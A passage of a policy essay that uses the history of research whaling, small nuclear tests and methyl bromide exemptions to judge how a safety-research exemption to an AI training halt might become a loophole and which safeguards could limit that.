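Article VIII's procedure did little to restrain Japan. Members must send proposed permits to the Commission's Scientific Committee for comment, but the committee can't refuse them. The Court found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met this requirement. An applicant can therefore follow every procedural rule for years while running a programme that doesn't qualify. The judgment came almost four years after Australia sued, which would be far too slow for a halt that might last one year.

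Japan cancelled the Antarctic hunt for a season and then began a new programme. The Institute of Cetacean Research, which carried out the hunts, describes a 12-year plan with a review after six years. Its two aims were to collect better data for managing minke whales and to model the Antarctic ecosystem. These resembled the old aims, but the programme now had an end date, a single species and a much smaller target. Even so, Japan caught more whales each season than in the two seasons before the judgment, when it caught 103 and 251. The changes to the programme may mean that the judgment worked as intended, or that Japan had learned what kind of programme would be accepted.

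In 2019 Japan left the International Whaling Commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, taking 256 whales that year. It stopped its research catches and ended its Antarctic hunt, which the International Court of Justice's 2014 judgment alone had not stopped. This doesn't prove that science was a pretext, because Japan no longer needed research permits to catch whales. But if its research had required killing Antarctic whales, it would probably have kept killing some. A laboratory under a strict AI halt might likewise leave, by moving to a country without one.

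### Very small nuclear tests

American nuclear weapons laboratories had a more convincing case for an exemption. The United States suspended nuclear testing on 31 October 1958. The following June, designers at the Los Alamos laboratory reported that a fire or crash might start a nuclear explosion in some weapons by setting off the conventional explosive at a single point. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) reports that this put the safety of four weapon systems in doubt. Engineers couldn't check them by calculation, and the moratorium ruled out a normal test.

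Los Alamos proposed experiments with much less nuclear material than a weapon contains. Each series would begin with too little material for any nuclear reaction, and researchers would add more in small steps until they could measure the start of a reaction. President Eisenhower approved the plan after the Atomic Energy Commission assured him that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive. Los Alamos carried out 35 experiments, starting in January 1960. The largest released as much nuclear energy as four-tenths of a pound of high explosive, about ten times as much as any other.

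The experiments led engineers to refit one weapon with a safer design. A B-52 bomber later crashed at Palomares in Spain, and the explosive in one of its bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt, who worked at Los Alamos, estimate that a significant nuclear explosion would have been over a thousand times more likely without the refit. Even if they exaggerate, this is a clear example of exempt work preventing a catastrophe.

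The exemption also stayed small. It had a limit measured in a physical unit, each series dealt with a particular weapon, and the president himself had to approve it. But it lasted only 20 months, because the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Even in that time, Los Alamos also used the method to collect general data on nuclear materials, and the work restored some of the testing skills that had dispersed during the moratorium's first year. Those skills helped the country resume full testing quickly. Exempt AI projects could similarly help a laboratory resume training frontier models quickly.

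When governments negotiated a permanent ban, the exemption became much harder to limit. The table combines figures from Thorn and Westervelt with figures from ACRONYM's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), an account by a disarmament group. Some of the later figures are based on reports of private talks.

| Who wanted small tests | Largest nuclear yield, in equivalent weight of explosive |
|---|---|
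| Eisenhower administration, 1959 | 1 pound |
| Carter administration, late 1970s | 100 pounds |
| United States, 1994 | 4 pounds |
| Britain, 1994–95 | 40 to 50 kilograms |
| Russia, 1994–95 | At least 10 tons |
| France, 1994–95 | 100 to 300 tons |
| US Department of Defense, 1995 | 500 tons |

The last figure is about a million times the first. Countries without America's equipment said they needed larger explosions to learn the same things, so each favoured a limit that suited its own technology. AI laboratories would probably favour compute limits that suited them in the same way. China wanted to keep the right to use nuclear explosions for mining and construction. Specialists objected that these explosions would also yield military data, and that inspectors could hardly rule this out.

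An independent panel of scientists then assessed how useful the tests would be. *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995) found that explosions equivalent to less than four pounds of TNT would add little to what the United States had learned from over 1,000 earlier tests. Tests of 500 tons could be useful, but only if they continued indefinitely, which would turn a ban on testing into a limit on the size of explosions.

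On 11 August 1995 President Clinton decided to seek a ban on nuclear tests of any size. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995), an official explained that the Department of Defense had wanted the 500-ton tests in the unlikely case that an essential weapon developed a fault serious enough to require a redesign. Other countries were very unlikely to agree to allow these tests. The administration decided to rely on a clause that lets a country withdraw from the treaty if its supreme national interests require it, and to spend billions of dollars on computer simulation and other ways of checking weapons without nuclear tests.

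A withdrawal clause has an advantage over a standing exemption because a president who uses it must do so openly and accept the political damage. Under a similar rule for an AI halt, no laboratory could apply to carry out a frontier training run as exempt work, but the head of government could suspend the halt in an emergency and give reasons. A total ban would be a much worse choice for safety research as a whole. The United States could give up small nuclear tests because it already understood its weapons well. AI researchers lack comparable knowledge of frontier models and would need to study the models to gain it.

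### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers pump into soil to kill pests, damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required developed countries to stop using it for most purposes by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. The treaty's members can exempt uses they judge critical. The two main conditions, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Methyl Bromide*, are that going without the gas would significantly disrupt a market and that no technically and economically feasible alternative exists.

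The amounts authorised under this exemption fell nearly every year, though at first it seemed likely to turn out like the others. Down To Earth (2004) reported that the members had agreed to more than 12,500 tonnes for 2005 by March 2004 and added over 2,600 later that year. Campaigners called the exemption a loophole. Figures from TEAP (2024), the treaty's technical panel, show that the members authorised about 16,040 tonnes for 2005, 6,990 for 2008, 3,572 for 2010 and 484 for 2014. The amount rose to 745 tonnes in 2015, when developing countries reached their own deadline. Canada made the only request for 2025, for 2.85 tonnes to treat a strawberry nursery.

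The way the members ran the exemption partly explains this. A country had to apply for an exemption for a particular crop and year, rather than grant its own as Japan had done with whaling. A committee of specialists, who disclosed their interests, could recommend less than the country asked for. Countries had to use up existing stocks first and produce a plan for phasing out the remaining uses. The totals were public. In 2005, countries used only about 72 percent of the amount authorised, which gave the members good grounds to authorise less.

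The more important reason is that farmers found substitutes for methyl bromide. Once another treatment kept their strawberries healthy at a reasonable price, they had little reason to apply for exemptions. EPA's *List of Critical Uses* names ginger, tobacco, pistachios and golf courses among the uses that dropped out in the United States. In developing countries, the treaty's fund and other donors helped pay for the change, and users had replaced 91.5 percent of the controlled uses by the deadline.

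The totals are incomplete. The treaty never limited the use of methyl bromide against foreign pests in traded goods, and by 2026 this use was the main subject of the methyl bromide chapter in TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026). Only countries that apply for exemptions have to report their stocks. TEAP suspects that unreported stocks come to about 1,000 tonnes, some 350 times Canada's last request, so part of the apparent decline may be due to farmers using uncounted gas.

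### Whether an AI exemption would shrink

A regulator could copy the way the treaty's members ran their exemption, since annual decisions, outside specialists and published totals would all work for AI. The equivalent of stocks would be capability discoveries that a laboratory has made but not yet used, and applicants should have to declare these.

The incentives are less favourable for AI. Farmers were glad to give up methyl bromide once they could, but AI companies want capability for its own sake, much as Japan's government wanted a whaling industry, and no substitute will change that. Some projects may be able to replace the dangerous part, for example by using a smaller model instead of a frontier one, and a regulator can ask at each renewal whether such a substitute has become available. But the need for safety research itself may well grow during a halt as researchers discover new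 problems.

Damage is also harder to measure for AI work than for methyl bromide. A tonne of methyl bromide that reaches the atmosphere does the same damage whoever releases it, but an hour of computing can be harmless or can lead to a much better way to train models. A fall in total exempt compute therefore wouldn't prove that the danger was falling.

An AI exemption therefore probably won't shrink unless someone keeps working to narrow it. Nearly half of the projects halted by the 2014 pause on biology research won exceptions, which suggests that pressure for exemptions begins early.

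### Warning signs

Several changes would suggest that an exemption is becoming a loophole. Each can also have an innocent cause, so each is a reason to investigate.

| Warning sign | What the regulator can track | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Scale beyond the stated aim | Compute used, compared with what the question needs | Early results were noisy |
| Few published safety results | Completed findings per chip-hour, including failed experiments and sealed reports | The research is difficult or at an early stage |
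| Exempt methods in products | Code from exempt projects in training runs and customer services | The regulator approved a repair |
| Renewals without review | Share of renewals that reviewers cut or refuse, and hours spent on each | The projects are going well |
| Capability rising during the halt | Models' scores, and the compute needed to reach a fixed score | Customers have found better ways to use the models |

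JARPA II clearly showed the first two signs. Its unused quota is another sign worth checking for in AI exemptions. If a laboratory gets approval for a million agent-hours, uses 100,000 and still reports everything it promised, it asked for too much, and its next application deserves more skepticism. In the London Whale trades, by contrast, the positions kept growing.

Renewals are probably the easiest sign of a loophole to overlook, because they don't make news. If reviewers have approved 200 renewals in a row without changing any, the applications may all have been unusually good, or the reviewers may have stopped reading them.

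### Safeguards and what they cost

A cap on total exempt compute limits growth directly, whereas reviewers who judge projects one at a time never have to consider whether there are too many. Under a cap, approving one laboratory's project leaves less compute for the others, so rivals have a reason to challenge weak applications, which partly makes up for the lack of appeals against approvals. The AI Futures Project points out that bribery is also easier to catch under a cap than when the decision rests on an assessor's opinion. But a cap will sometimes exclude a good project because others applied first, so the regulator should hold some compute in reserve.

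Approvals should expire unless the regulator renews them, so that applicants have to ask again if they want to continue. The main drawback is the time renewals take. If each one takes a team two weeks, renewing every three months uses about 15 percent of the team's working time, and renewing every year uses about 4 percent. Short approvals make sense for dangerous experiments but would waste time on a cheap study of an existing model.

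A ban on commercial use of results from exempt work removes the best reason to relabel other work as safety research. The ban has to continue after the halt, perhaps for a year, or companies will store their results until they can use them. This is the most awkward safeguard for honest researchers, because a safety method protects nobody until a company puts it into a product. The ban therefore needs an exception for approved repairs, which companies will also try to widen. Some companies will also fund less safety research if they can't use the results.

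Independent reviewers are the clearest difference between the whaling and methyl bromide exemptions. In AI, many of the people who understand the work are employed by the laboratories, own shares in them or hope to work there. Barring people with these conflicts of interest would leave fewer reviewers, who might decide more slowly and miss technical points. Requiring reviewers to disclose their conflicts, as the methyl bromide committee does, would exclude fewer experts but protect less against bias. The regulator could also appoint someone whose job is to appeal against approvals.

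Penalties have to be larger when violations are less likely to be caught. In the earlier example, a relabelled experiment costs $10 million and yields a method worth $50 million if it stays secret. Suppose a company that gets caught loses the method and pays a fine. If inspectors catch 72 percent of such cases, a fine of about $6 million makes relabelling unprofitable on average. If they catch 20 percent, the fine has to be about $150 million.

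Large fines also deter honest teams. If inspectors wrongly punish 1 percent of honest projects, a $150 million fine costs an average of $1.5 million per honest project, which is more than a small interpretability study might cost. The heaviest penalties should therefore apply only to false records and hidden work. If a team described its project truthfully but misjudged its effects, ending the project is enough.

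A rule that withdraws approval when results don't appear would have ended JARPA II years earlier. But good research often produces nothing for a while. Suppose a worthwhile project has a 30 percent chance of a useful result in each six-month period. A regulator who withdraws approval after one empty period will end 70 percent of such projects. Waiting for two empty periods ends 49 percent, and waiting for four ends 24 percent, though it also lets a worthless project run for two years. The rule does much less damage if a well-run experiment that fails counts as a result. A team would then lose approval for not doing what it had registered, or for repeating a failed approach without a new reason.

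### Whether strict rules defeat the purpose

Some researchers would object that so many conditions would leave little of the exemption. If each of the six safeguards stops or drives away a tenth of the remaining honest work, only 53 percent is left. The best work may be lost first, because a small academic group can't afford to hire people to do the paperwork, while a company with a valuable project to disguise can. The regulator might then receive fewer applications, with a larger share of dishonest ones.

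Gan's model gives this objection some support. In the model, halving the productivity of safety research cuts the benefit of a year's pause by about 20 percentage points, while letting a fifth of safety compute advance capability cuts it by only about 6. Rules strict enough to prevent all of that leakage would therefore do more harm than good if they also halved the productivity of safety research.

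The comparison assumes that leakage stops at a fifth, but nothing guarantees this without safeguards. The model also leaves out dangerous experiments and stolen results, which strict rules help prevent. In the model, even research at half its productivity does much more good than using the same compute to serve customers, so a strict exemption can still be much better than none.

The safeguards also differ in how much honest work they prevent. A total cap, a public tally and independent review hinder a good team fairly little, while short approvals, large fines and a ban on commercial use can hinder it a great deal. A regulator could apply the first three to everyone and the others in proportion to the danger. Two researchers studying an existing model on a fixed set of isolated chips might need only a place under the cap and a yearly renewal. A laboratory that wants to run months of reinforcement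 learning on its best model should face all of these rules. If it finds them too burdensome, it can propose a smaller project.
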